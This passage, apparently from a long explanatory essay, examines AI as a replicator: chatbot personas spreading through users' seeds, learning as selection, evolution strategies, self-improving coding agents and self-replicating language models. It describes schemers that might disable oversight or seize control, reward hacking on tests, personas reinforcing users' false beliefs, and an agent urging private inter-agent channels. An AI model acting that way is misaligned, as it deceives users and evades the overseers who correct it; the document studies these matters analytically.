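| 10% | 80% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 50% or more | 0% |

The model's rewriting can thus cancel a twofold advantage in reposting if it is biased strongly enough against the favored text. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why knowing which texts people prefer to share is not enough to predict which ones will become common.

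### Blackmore's third replicator

Blackmore thinks machines have begun to host a third replicator, after genes and memes. She calls it the treme (originally the teme) and defines it as digital information that silicon-based technology copies, varies and selects independently of human control. Memes arose when a product of genes, the human brain, became capable of a new kind of copying, and she thinks tremes arise in the same way from a product of memes. She expects tremes to spread for their own benefit and doubts that people can now stop the process.

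Under Dawkins's definition, digital files became replicators as soon as computers could copy them, and he classed self-replicating patterns in computers as memes. Blackmore's third replicator differs from these only in that machines do the copying, varying and selecting. Servers copy files without a person requesting each copy, and the transmission chains show that language models can vary texts without human help. It is harder to establish that machines also select without people. Social media feeds select posts automatically, but they rely heavily on what people click, so human taste still partly determines which posts are shown.

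Kumar and colleagues' Core War experiment comes closer to what Blackmore describes, since a language model varied the warriors, which were then selected by their results in simulated battles. But people chose the contest and could end it at any time, so the warriors were not independent of human control.

Blackmore supports her claim with the growth of AI and with systems that communicate without human intervention. These are evidence of copying and perhaps of variation. To support the rest of the claim, she would need a case in which digital information became common because of its effects on machines, under conditions that nobody had set up for that purpose. Her idea is better treated as a prediction than as a description of something that already exists.

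### Personas that spread through their users

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes users who began posting text on behalf of chatbot personas, which are characters that a chatbot keeps up over a conversation. Lopez searched Reddit by hand, looked through hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts, and recorded 115 cases. Lopez guesses that the total is between about 2,000 and tens of thousands.

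The accounts followed a similar pattern. A user reported having "awakened" an AI, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o, and then posted long AI-written manifestos about consciousness, recursion and spirals. Many users also shared what Lopez calls seeds and spores. A seed is a short prompt intended to evoke a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. A spore is a fuller record that allows a particular persona to continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half the time they produced the expected kind of persona, even on the newer GPT-5.

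Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few in the following months, and a sudden increase at the start of April. Activity declined in August, around the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which it restored a few days later. Only about half the original cases were still active in December, according to a comment, evidently by Lopez, on a later essay.

Lopez observed that people reposted AI-written text and that some of this text evoked similar personas elsewhere. A piece of such text, or seed, is a replicator under Dawkins's definition if people paste it unchanged, and an active one if its wording affects how often they share it. The persona is better seen as one of the seed's effects. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas likewise argues that the replicator is a pattern of information that can exist in models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. He concludes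 that a persona's apparent kindness doesn't indicate whether the pattern harms its users. A persona could sincerely express a wish for friendship while the text that evokes it spreads in ways that harm the user.

Lopez calls most of the relationships parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced users' false beliefs. But the sample includes only people who posted publicly, and few full conversations were available. One commenter called the claim that most cases were parasitic deeply unsupported, and another suggested that many users may simply have believed they were helping a fellow being who was in trouble.

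The claim that selection produced the personas goes further. It would require evidence that the seeds varied, that some versions spread more because of their wording, and that the successful features persisted in later versions. Lopez documents a lot of text but measures none of these things, and allows that the AI may have arrived by chance at a pattern that perpetuates itself.

The similarity of the personas has other possible explanations. Lopez reports that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and that some users were upset to find what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts. Independent origins suggest that the personas were like salt crystals, which take the same shape without being copied from one another. Lopez also suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March 2025 started the wave, and considers GPT-4o almost the only model that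 produced these personas unprompted. A change in one widely used model could create thousands of similar cases at once without any text passing between them.

Shared training data could have the same effect. The pseudonymous blog post *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) examines the word "ache", which many personas used for the lack of continuity between chats. Lopez wonders whether the word describes a real experience. The post replies that the personas are not independent witnesses, because models learn from largely the same text, and later models may have learned from the personas' manifestos. It suggests asking models from before the personas appeared neutral questions about the gap between chats, and training two otherwise identical models, one with the manifestos and one without.

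The seeds' success on other models is the best evidence that transmission played some part, but Lopez's trials did not compare the seeds with other prompts. If any mystical prompt of the same length produced a similar persona about half the time, the seeds would be triggering a tendency the model already had, which Boudry would not count as replication.

Douglas makes predictions that could help settle the matter. If selection is strong, the texts should divide into distinct strains suited to different routes, such as Reddit posts or long private relationships. Features that help a persona spread should persist, while decorative ones such as spirals should change more freely. He writes that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. He also notes that a model could try several approaches and keep what works. A seed's success would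 then be due to the model's own design work as well as selection.

The figures in the replies to his essay are too rough to test this. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI safety had the impression that submissions of this kind had fallen to between a third and a half of their former number. Another commenter thought that new cases had mostly stopped once GPT-4o was gone, which would fit a cause inside that model better than a self-sustaining chain of seeds.

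Social platforms for AI agents may be a better place to look for replicating texts, because agents there can repost text without a human user. A comment under Lopez's post mentions an agent on Moltbook, one such platform, that called for private channels between agents. It signed its messages with the alchemical symbol for fire, which many of the 2025 personas also used. The shared symbol is weak evidence of descent from those personas, because the agent's model could have learned it from training data or its owner could have put it in the prompt.

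Dawkins's proposed experiment with the national anthem would be a better test. Researchers could release several versions of a harmless seed in equal numbers among agents on a closed network, and count how often agents passed on each one. If one version spread faster, and its copies also spread faster when the researchers started again with equal numbers, that would be evidence of selection. The researchers would also have to check that agents were passing on the text they received, since a model that writes the same seed from scratch every time would give the same counts.

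## Learning compared with selection

Psychologists, neuroscientists and engineers have often described learning as a kind of evolution inside a single brain or machine. A learner tries various things, and those that work better come to dominate its behaviour. This resembles Dawkins's differential survival, but it is an example of that principle only if learning copies something.

### Selection theories of the mind

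The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that creative thought consists of blind variation and selective retention. A person produces many ideas without knowing which will work, tests them, and keeps the ones that do. Campbell also required a mechanism that preserves, duplicates or propagates the successful ideas. Preserving an idea is much easier than duplicating it. An idea that stays in one person's memory has survived, but it has no copies until somebody else learns it.

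Gabora (2013) objects that successive ideas do not form a generation to select from. In a series of sketches, such as Picasso's for *Guernica*, each sketch affects the standards by which the artist judges the next. Shifting standards don't rule out selection, since the parasites in Tierra also changed which hosts did well. The objection is stronger if the artist throws away each sketch before starting another, because then no two sketches compete.

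B. F. Skinner's article "Selection by Consequences" (1981) applies the same idea to behaviour. A hungry rat presses a lever, food arrives, and the rat presses more often. The response is supposed to be the thing copied. Later presses can even inherit variations. For example, if a trainer rewards only hard presses, the rat soon presses harder. By Godfrey-Smith's definition, a later press might just count as a replicate of an earlier one, since the earlier press helped to cause it and helps to explain its force. But many earlier presses contribute to each later one, and only a single rat, slightly altered, persists from one press to the next.

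In *Neural Darwinism* (1987), the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman argued that selection acts on groups of neurons. A developing brain forms many different groups, and experience strengthens the connections of those whose activity proves useful. A strengthened group gains influence, but it does not produce another group like itself.

### Bayesian updating

The mathematical resemblance between learning and selection is closer than these theories suggest. Bayes's rule tells a reasoner how to revise the probabilities of rival hypotheses after an observation. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to what the reasoner then observed, and the rule is

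new probability = old probability × likelihood / average likelihood

Bayesian updating is the discrete replicator equation, with probability in place of a variety's share and likelihood in place of fitness. Shalizi noticed this in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), and Harper noticed it independently in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009).

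Suppose a coin may be biased, and a reasoner considers three hypotheses, under which its chance of landing heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The reasoner initially gives these hypotheses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first toss comes up heads. The average likelihood, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.41, so the probability of the third hypothesis rises from 0.20 to 0.20 × 0.8 / 0.41, or about 0.39. The second toss is also heads and the third is tails.

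| Chance of heads under the hypothesis | Starting probability | After one head | After two heads | After two heads and a tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50.0% | 24.4% | 9.0% | 20.2% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 36.6% | 33.6% | 47.4% |
| 80% | 20.0% | 39.0% | 57.4% | 32.4% |

The same numbers could apply to a server with 1,000 programs of three kinds. It starts with 500, 300 and 200 programs of the three kinds, and 20%, 50% and 80% of them respectively survive the first hour, leaving 100, 150 and 160. If the operator refills the server by copying survivors picked at random, the expected shares are 24.4%, 36.6% and 39.0%, the same as in the column for one head. The final tail corresponds to an hour in which conditions reverse and the kind that previously survived best does badly.

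Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as natural selection "without variation, in a fluctuating environment". Updating never introduces a new hypothesis, and a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, just as a variety with no members stays absent from the population.

Harper shows that Bayesian updating is a special case of the replicator equation. In a population, a variety's fitness can depend on how common the other varieties are, as a parasite's depends on the supply of hosts. In Bayesian updating, fitness corresponds to the probability a hypothesis assigns to the data, which doesn't depend on how plausible the rival hypotheses are. For example, the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 20% of the time always assigns heads a probability of 20%.

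### Why the same equation can describe different processes

A hypothesis with a probability of 39% is a single hypothesis, whereas the 390 programs that make up 39% of the refilled server are separate, so one can mutate while the other 389 stay the same. A variety with only one program can also die out by chance. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a thousand cannot be lost this way, and enough favourable evidence will always raise its probability again.

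The replicator equation describes the shares of any total whose parts each grow in proportion to their size. If one savings account pays 5% interest and another pays 2%, the first account's share of the combined savings follows the equation, although the bank copies nothing. Iacovacci (2026) points out in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that many systems have this form without being cases of Bayesian inference. Harper likewise calls results such as Fisher's theorem mathematical facts that happen to model evolution, rather than facts about natural selection itself.

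Selection also stops matching Bayes's rule once copying introduces mutations. As Iacovacci explains, Akyıldız (2017) found in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* that the equation for selection with mutation corresponds to part of a different calculation, which estimates something that changes between observations. For example, if a cheat may swap the coin after any toss, the reasoner has to move some probability from each hypothesis to the others before using the next toss. This step corresponds to mutation.

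Iacovacci prefers to compare evolution with a series of experiments. Each mutation is a treatment that the mutant offspring receives, and the unmutated parent is the control. If the mutant leaves twelve offspring in a period when its parent leaves ten, the estimated effect of the mutation is +2. This comparison has the advantage of including parents and offspring. In its simplest form, however, it requires mutations to happen regardless of whether they will help. This is roughly true of point mutations in DNA but not of changes an engineer makes to an agent.

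A computer can carry out Bayesian updating with or without copies. To estimate a robot's position, a program called a particle filter might keep 1,000 guesses. After each sensor reading, it copies the guesses that fit the reading well and drops those that fit badly. These guesses are replicators in Dawkins's sense, but the program approximates a calculation that someone could do on paper without replicators. The equation is the same either way, so one has to look at the steps of the procedure to tell whether anything is copied.

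### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a learner's behaviour according to rewards. The psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller studied simple rules of this kind in the 1950s. In one such rule, the learner picks an action at random according to its current probabilities and receives a reward *r* between 0 and 1. It then raises the probability *p* of the chosen action and lowers the others:

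chosen action: *p* becomes *p* + *θr*(1 − *p*)

every other action: *p* becomes *p* − *θrp*

The number *θ* sets the size of the steps. Suppose action A always earns 0.8, action B always earns 0.4, *θ* is 0.1, and the learner picks each action with probability 0.5. If it picks A, the probability of A rises to 0.54. If it picks B, the probability of A falls to 0.48, because B's reward, though smaller, still makes B more likely. The two outcomes are equally likely, so on average the probability of A rises to 0.51.

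In general, the expected change in an action's probability is *θp*(*r* − *r̄*), where *r̄* is the average reward. This is the continuous-time form of the replicator equation, in which a share grows at a rate equal to its excess fitness. Luck affects each step but averages out if the steps are small and frequent. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a version of Bush and Mosteller's learning converges to replicator dynamics in this limit. They present the result as a "non-biological interpretation" of evolutionary game theory, which seems right because the learner holds a list of probabilities and no copies of action A.

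Engineers use a more elaborate form of reinforcement learning to train language models. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make answers with above-average scores more probable. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes GRPO with error-free scoring as "pure selection", because probability moves from below-average kinds of answer to above-average ones.

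Ordinary training only approximates the replicator equation, though. A language model calculates a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient ascent on those scores changes each one at a rate of *p*(*r* − *r̄*). The replicator equation requires a rate of *r* − *r̄*, without the factor *p*. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) therefore treats the equation as an idealisation that simplifies the mathematics. Natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, does reproduce the replicator equation.

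The extra factor matters most for rare options. For example, a model might start with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, where the right answer earns 1 and the only wrong answer earns 0. With the same step size, that chance reaches 50% after about 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation and about 54 under ordinary gradient ascent. Real models are more complicated because all their answers depend on the same weights, so training on one answer can make others more or less likely.

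### Gradient descent and methods that keep populations

Gradient descent, the usual method of training, works on one set of weights. Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, its error is (*w* − 3)², and *w* is currently 1. The slope of the error is −4, so subtracting 0.1 times the slope moves *w* to 1.4. The program uses calculus to find the better direction and overwrites the old weight. A breeder without the slope would have to make several copies of the model with slightly different weights, test them all and keep the best.

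In terms of the Price equation, a model trained by gradient descent is a population of one. The selection term is zero because there are no other models to select among, so all of the improvement falls under the transmission term, the difference between the old weights and the new. If a company trains ten models by gradient descent and releases the best, it has selected among the ten, but this selection explains only which model it released.

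Genetic algorithms fit Dawkins's principle straightforwardly. They keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the better ones with random mutations, often combine parts of two parents, and discard the rest. Evolution strategies are a related family of methods, and despite their name they are a less clear case. Researchers had thought them impractical for adjusting the billions of weights in a language model until Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to fine-tune whole models. Each round has four steps:

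1. The program makes 30 variants of the model by adding small random numbers to all its weights.
2. Each variant attempts the task and receives a score.
3. The program rescales the scores so that their average is zero.
4. It multiplies each variant's random changes by that variant's rescaled score, averages the results, and adds a fraction of the average to the original weights.

The next round starts from this one updated model, and none of the 30 variants survives. Variants that did badly affect the next round as much as those that did well, because their scores are negative and the update moves the weights in the opposite direction from their random changes. An organism that dies young has no such influence on later generations.

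Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, explain the procedure as a way of estimating a gradient without calculus. They describe it in terms of genotypes, mutations and fitness, but it optimises the centre of a cloud of variants. They prove that for very large models, the update approaches the ordinary gradient if the random changes are small enough. Their own method can use populations of more than a million variants, and it reduces the computation this takes by giving each variant's changes a simpler structure. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, found that this method's average update is a transformed version of the gradient of a smoothed score. The method can therefore be closer to gradient descent than to natural selection, even with a million variants per round.

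Like natural selection at high mutation rates, which favoured mutation-tolerant programs in Avida, an evolution strategy favours weights that still score well when slightly altered. Qiu and colleagues think this helps to prevent reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted. When they trained a model to give short answers, GRPO in some runs produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless they added a penalty for departing too far from the original model. The evolution strategy did not do this even without a penalty. Their explanation is that when a set of weights produces reward hacking, slightly altered versions of it seldom score well too. This is plausible, but the experiment only compared the two methods' results and did not test the explanation separately.

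Studies disagree on how well the evolution strategy performs compared with GRPO. Qiu and colleagues tested both on Countdown, a task in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Averaged over seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, and the better of two GRPO set-ups raised it by 21.4. One model with three billion weights went from 10.0% to 60.5% with the evolution strategy and to 32.5% with GRPO. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), which tested Countdown and three mathematical tasks, found the two methods within three or four points of each other. It suggests that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the discrepancy, so the large advantage reported earlier is uncertain.

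The same paper reports that the evolution strategy made models forget other abilities. According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), the proposed reason is that the method makes larger changes and spreads them over more of the weights. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replies that nobody has verified that these changes cause the forgetting. It also finds that, given several attempts at each problem, models fine-tuned with the evolution strategy solve more problems at least once than models trained with GRPO, whose answers become less varied. The replicator equation would predict this loss of variety under GRPO, since probability keeps moving towards the answers that already do well.

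Population-based training is much closer to natural selection, even though every model in it learns by gradient descent. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained between 10 and 80 models at once, each with its own settings, such as the size of its training steps. In one version, the program regularly ranks the models and replaces the weights and settings of each model in the bottom 20% with a copy of those of a model in the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continues.

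This procedure meets Lewontin's conditions, and the copies inherit both their parents' settings and what their parents learned. Jaderberg and colleagues could draw a family tree of a whole training run, with a branch wherever one model had copied another. Such a tree would make no sense for ordinary gradient descent.

Copying raised the best model's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. The lower figures come from training the same number of models without copying. Copying both the weights and the settings worked better than copying only one of them.

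A toy problem in the same paper shows why copying helps. The score depends on two numbers and can reach at most 1.2. One model can improve only the first number and the other only the second, so both stop at about 0.4 when trained separately. When the weaker model regularly copies the stronger one's numbers and slightly changes its own direction of improvement, they reach the highest score. Copying lets one model build on what another has already achieved, which is cumulative selection. A recent version for language models, *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), copies a donor's weights and mixes the two models' settings before mutating them.

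| Method | What exists during training | Where the next weights come from | Do rival variants leave copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | One set of weights | A calculated change to the current weights | No |
| Evolution strategy of Qiu and colleagues | One set of weights and 30 temporary variants | The current weights plus a weighted average of the variants' changes | No |
| Genetic algorithm | A population | Mutated or combined copies of the better candidates | Yes |
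| Population-based training | A population | Gradient descent, and copies of better models | Yes |

### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris applied selection to the contents of a single AI model. They use their behavioural selection model to predict an AI's motivations by considering its cognitive patterns, meaning whatever inside the AI drives its behaviour, such as a goal or a habit. A pattern influences the AI's actions, the actions influence its rewards, and the rewards influence which patterns training strengthens. Mallen and Shlegeris ask which patterns would, through the actions they cause, do most to secure their own influence once the AI is deployed.

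A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three prominent answers. A coding AI, for example, might earn rewards by passing automated tests, some of which it could pass by cheating.

| Kind of pattern | What it aims at | During training | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake | Cheats where cheating pays | Looks for new ways to get what it aims at |
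| Schemer | Long-term power, as a means to some other goal | Cheats where cheating pays | May disable oversight or try to take control |
| Kludge | A collection of narrower aims that happened to earn reward | Cheats where cheating pays | Is unlikely to pursue strategies with no precedent in training |

All three behave alike in training, because each produces the behaviour that training rewards most, but they differ once circumstances change. The post therefore warns against inferring a motive when current AIs cheat on tests, as they often do. A general desire for reward would be worrying in a more powerful AI, whereas a set of habits tuned to the training tasks would be less likely to generalise into a competent attempt to take control.

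During training, a reward strengthens or weakens patterns within a single set of weights, as experience does with Edelman's groups of neurons. A strengthened pattern has more influence on the AI's behaviour, but it has not been copied, so it is not a replicator and is better described as something that persists and grows.

In deployment, by contrast, the company copies the weights to many computers, and the pattern with them. If the behaviour the pattern produced led the company to choose this AI over a rival, the pattern is even an active replicator. But the company copies the whole file, so a useless or harmful pattern spreads just as far as a useful one in the same file. This resembles biological hitchhiking, except that there is no sexual reproduction to separate the patterns. The file of weights is therefore the more natural unit to call the replicator.

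Mallen and Shlegeris's argument mostly still holds, because it requires rewards to affect which patterns gain influence, and that can happen without copying. But this conclusion undermines any assumption that selection alone will determine which of the three kinds of pattern prevails. If they produce identical behaviour in training, they earn identical rewards. Under the replicator equation, the ratios between them would then stay fixed, just as evidence never changes the relative probability of two hypotheses that make the same predictions. Under ordinary gradient ascent in the simple model above, whichever pattern started with more influence would increase its lead. Which pattern ends up in control would depend largely on what the AI was like before and on which patterns training can form most easily.

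The follow-up post describes the model as quite predictive in the short to medium term, but also acknowledges that the model omits the effect of an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main cause of the AI's motivations. The post attributes a large part of human motives to culture rather than to selection in the ancestral environment, and predicts something similar for AIs that can keep memories, learn continually and communicate with one another. Motivations could then spread between AIs while they are in use. If one AI's notes or messages gave another the same goal, the pattern would have been copied without training.

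## AI systems that produce their own successors

An AI agent can write a new version of itself. Unlike in most biological reproduction, the agent makes changes because it predicts they will work, and the new version can include improvements that the old one acquired through experience. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired changes Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on such changes.

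### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three modes of evolution:

- In Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps its inherited behaviour, and a population adapts only because better-adapted lineages grow faster.
- In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and their descendants inherit what they learned.
- In agent-directed evolution, an agent also produces variants of itself, an evaluator picks the best one, and that variant goes on to learn. The agent decides how many variants to produce.

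In their model, every individual chooses action *a* or action *b*. With probability *p*, the environment is in a state where only those who chose *a* reproduce. Otherwise, only those who chose *b* do. If a share *f* of a lineage chooses *a*, its expected logarithmic growth is a constant plus

*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would die out the first time the other state occurred. Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong *f* its growth regret:

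regret = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Near the optimum, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between *f* and *p*. Cutting regret to 1% of its starting value therefore means closing about 90% of the gap.

In the numerical example, *p* changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with *f* = 0.6, and everyone else has *f* = 0.4. The old behaviour now has a regret of 0.081, so the well-adapted lineage grows relative to the rest by a factor of about *e*^0.081 per generation. Growing from one in 10,000 to 90% of the population should take about (ln 90,000) / 0.081, or 141 generations, which is close to the simulated average of 145.

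With Lamarckian inheritance, the majority learns rather than being replaced by the minority. If learning closes 10% of the remaining gap in each generation, closing 90% of the original gap takes 22 generations. In the agent-directed mode, each variant first closes a random share of the gap, up to half, and learning then closes 10% of what is left.

| Mode | Generations to reach 1% of initial regret | Generations to reach 0.1% |
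|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 | 5.2 |

When an agent produces only one variant, the evaluator has no others to select from, so the drop from 22 generations to 6.2 is due to directed variation alone. Producing ten variants and keeping the best lowers the number by only another 2.3 generations.

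The ranking depends on favourable assumptions. Every variant moves in the right direction, though by an uncertain amount. The Darwinian population has no mutation, so it could never adapt if no agent had the right behaviour at the start. In this example, Lamarckian evolution is faster in the long run only if learning closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. The table also compares only generations, not cost. Lo and Zhao show that an agent trying to keep costs down should produce fewer variants when variants are expensive, when it learns well, or when the problem is so hard that even the best variant makes little progress.

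They also consider an evaluator with the wrong target, one that favours variants close to 0.5 when the best behaviour is 0.6. The agent's behaviour then settles at 0.5, and producing more variants only gets it there sooner. A lineage at 0.6 can still take over, but its growth advantage is about 0.02 per generation instead of 0.081. Rising from one in 10,000 to half the population would take it roughly 460 generations. With an evaluator aimed at 0.55, it would take about 1,800, so smaller errors last longer. The model corrects these errors only if real outcomes, rather than the faulty evaluator, determine which lineages grow.

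### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system evolves coding agents, which edit their own harness but leave the weights of the underlying language model unchanged. It works as follows:

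1. The archive starts with one simple agent that has two tools, a command line and a file editor.
2. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive. High-scoring agents have a better chance, as do agents with few offspring, and no agent's chance is zero.
3. The parent examines logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks and, if it can still edit code, on more.
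5. An agent that still works joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the others.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing Python software. The first agent had solved 20.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results are from 2025, and later systems have far exceeded them.

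The agents evolved tools for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing exact pieces of text. They also began making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best. These improvements worked with other models too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The harness code is the replicator here, since later agents inherit edits to it, while the model's weights are part of its environment.

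Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. When the first agent wrote all the changes, progress soon slowed, which supports the claim that better coding agents are better at improving agents. When the system kept only the latest working agent, a bad edit held back all later agents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a greedy version, with less exploration, reached only 39.7%. Performance dipped twice in the best agent's ancestry, much as harmful mutations preceded the EQU function in Avida.

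The Darwin Gödel Machine combines Lamarckian inheritance with selection. A parent's failures shape the code its offspring inherit, and parents with higher scores tend to leave more offspring. But working agents are never discarded, so variants differ in reproduction and not in survival. The agents also have less control than in Lo and Zhao's agent-directed mode. They design the changes, but a program they cannot edit determines the parents, the tests and the number of offspring.

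Later systems changed how parents are chosen and what evidence guides the edits. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents partly by how well their descendants perform. This measure is closer to biological fitness than a parent's own score, since an agent that codes well may write poor successors. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the later Mendel Gödel Machine solved 78.3%.

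*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare its records from two tasks, or its own record with one from an agent in another lineage. The agent can then adapt a successful technique to its own code, so a lineage can acquire a trait from an agent that is not its ancestor. On Polyglot, the system improved an agent built on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3%. The starting score was well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final 30.7%, so much of the difference between the two systems probably comes from better models.

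In some newer systems, less of the process is fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can edit its own procedure for making modifications. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer along with the coding agent. Evolving the reviewer could improve the evaluation, but it could also change the target, which is fixed in Lo and Zhao's model.

### Language models that reproduce

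The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the same language model in every generation. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) examines ways the model itself could reproduce.

| Mode | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the file of weights | The exact weights | None | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Retraining from a genome | A text | Errors in writing out the text | Evolves |
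| Weights as the genome | The weights | Random changes to the weights | Dies out, stops mutating or improves only slightly |
| Teaching | A text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | Copies the text almost exactly, but much of the knowledge is lost |
| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a collection of training texts | Changes to the training texts | Not tested |

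The second mode follows von Neumann's design. The genome is a Python program of 1,791 bytes. Running it builds a new model with about 1.2 million weights and trains that model to reproduce the program's text. When prompted with "Let there be life!", the trained model writes out the genome one byte at a time. Each byte is chosen partly at random, so the copy sometimes contains errors, which are the mutations. A surrounding program, which Hintze calls the box, runs the genomes and prompts the models but never inspects or edits a genome.

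Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring from each model. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. All the others failed to reproduce, because almost any change breaks a Python program. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores, so that some mutations would be harmless. One mutation changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment. All 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those offspring.

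To test selection, Hintze started with a poor copier, which produced exact copies only about 5.5% of the time. Its genome included 48 lines that together set the model's size and the details of its training, so mutations could change these in small steps. A population of 100 competed under a fixed computing budget, and those that copied accurately and with less computing left more working descendants. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. All 88 working members of the last generation had inherited the same two mutations, each of which had deleted the break between two lines and so disabled both.

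An earlier population had evolved very differently, because Hintze chose its parents only by how fast they replicated. One mutant hardly trained its model, which made it so fast that it supplied 99 of the 100 parents in one generation. The number of copies an agent makes is a poor measure of fitness if those copies cannot replicate. This mutant's offspring could not, and the population died out in the next generation.

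Three further lineages showed what happens to parts of a genome with and without selection. One carried a controller for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Hintze selected for the controller's score, which became perfect after 107 steps, helped by a routine that deliberately varied the controller and little else. The second carried a short story that had no effect on fitness. The story lost its title and some of its words, shrinking from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. The third carried 100 facts, of which 26 mutated in 300 steps.

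In the third mode, a model with 10,761 weights writes a program that copies the weights and randomly changes a few of them. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, again using the block game. Average accuracy rose from 50% to no more than 60%. At the highest rate, about one changed weight per copy, most populations died out because mutations damaged the copying program as well as the controller.

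Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. Their models began adding two characters to the copying program, which turned the rest of the mutation instruction into a comment. Such a lineage spreads because none of its offspring have fatal mutations, but it can no longer evolve. Software can copy itself perfectly, which Dawkins held no replicator does, so selection for accuracy can end evolution. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 new populations died out.

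The fourth mode used Qwen3-0.6B, a real language model with 0.6 billion weights. Hintze trained a child from random weights on text that the parent had generated. After two billion text fragments, or about two days on a specialised chip, the child could write out the genome almost perfectly, but it recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over chance on standard tests. Hintze also trained a grandchild on a genome written by one child, but measured only the first generation and expects each further generation to lose more.

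Hintze cautions that the evolved models were tiny, that the box supplied everything needed to run them, and that Claude Opus 5.5 had written their first genomes. Several leading models could also write a working genome, but the smallest model that succeeded was 45 times as large as Qwen3-0.6B. Models small enough to reproduce by teaching therefore cannot yet write the program they would need. Hintze suggests that a lineage could instead copy its weights exactly and fine-tune each copy on training texts that it also inherits and varies. This Lamarckian approach would avoid both the loss of knowledge and the end of variation, but nobody appears to have tested it in full.

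### Subliminal learning

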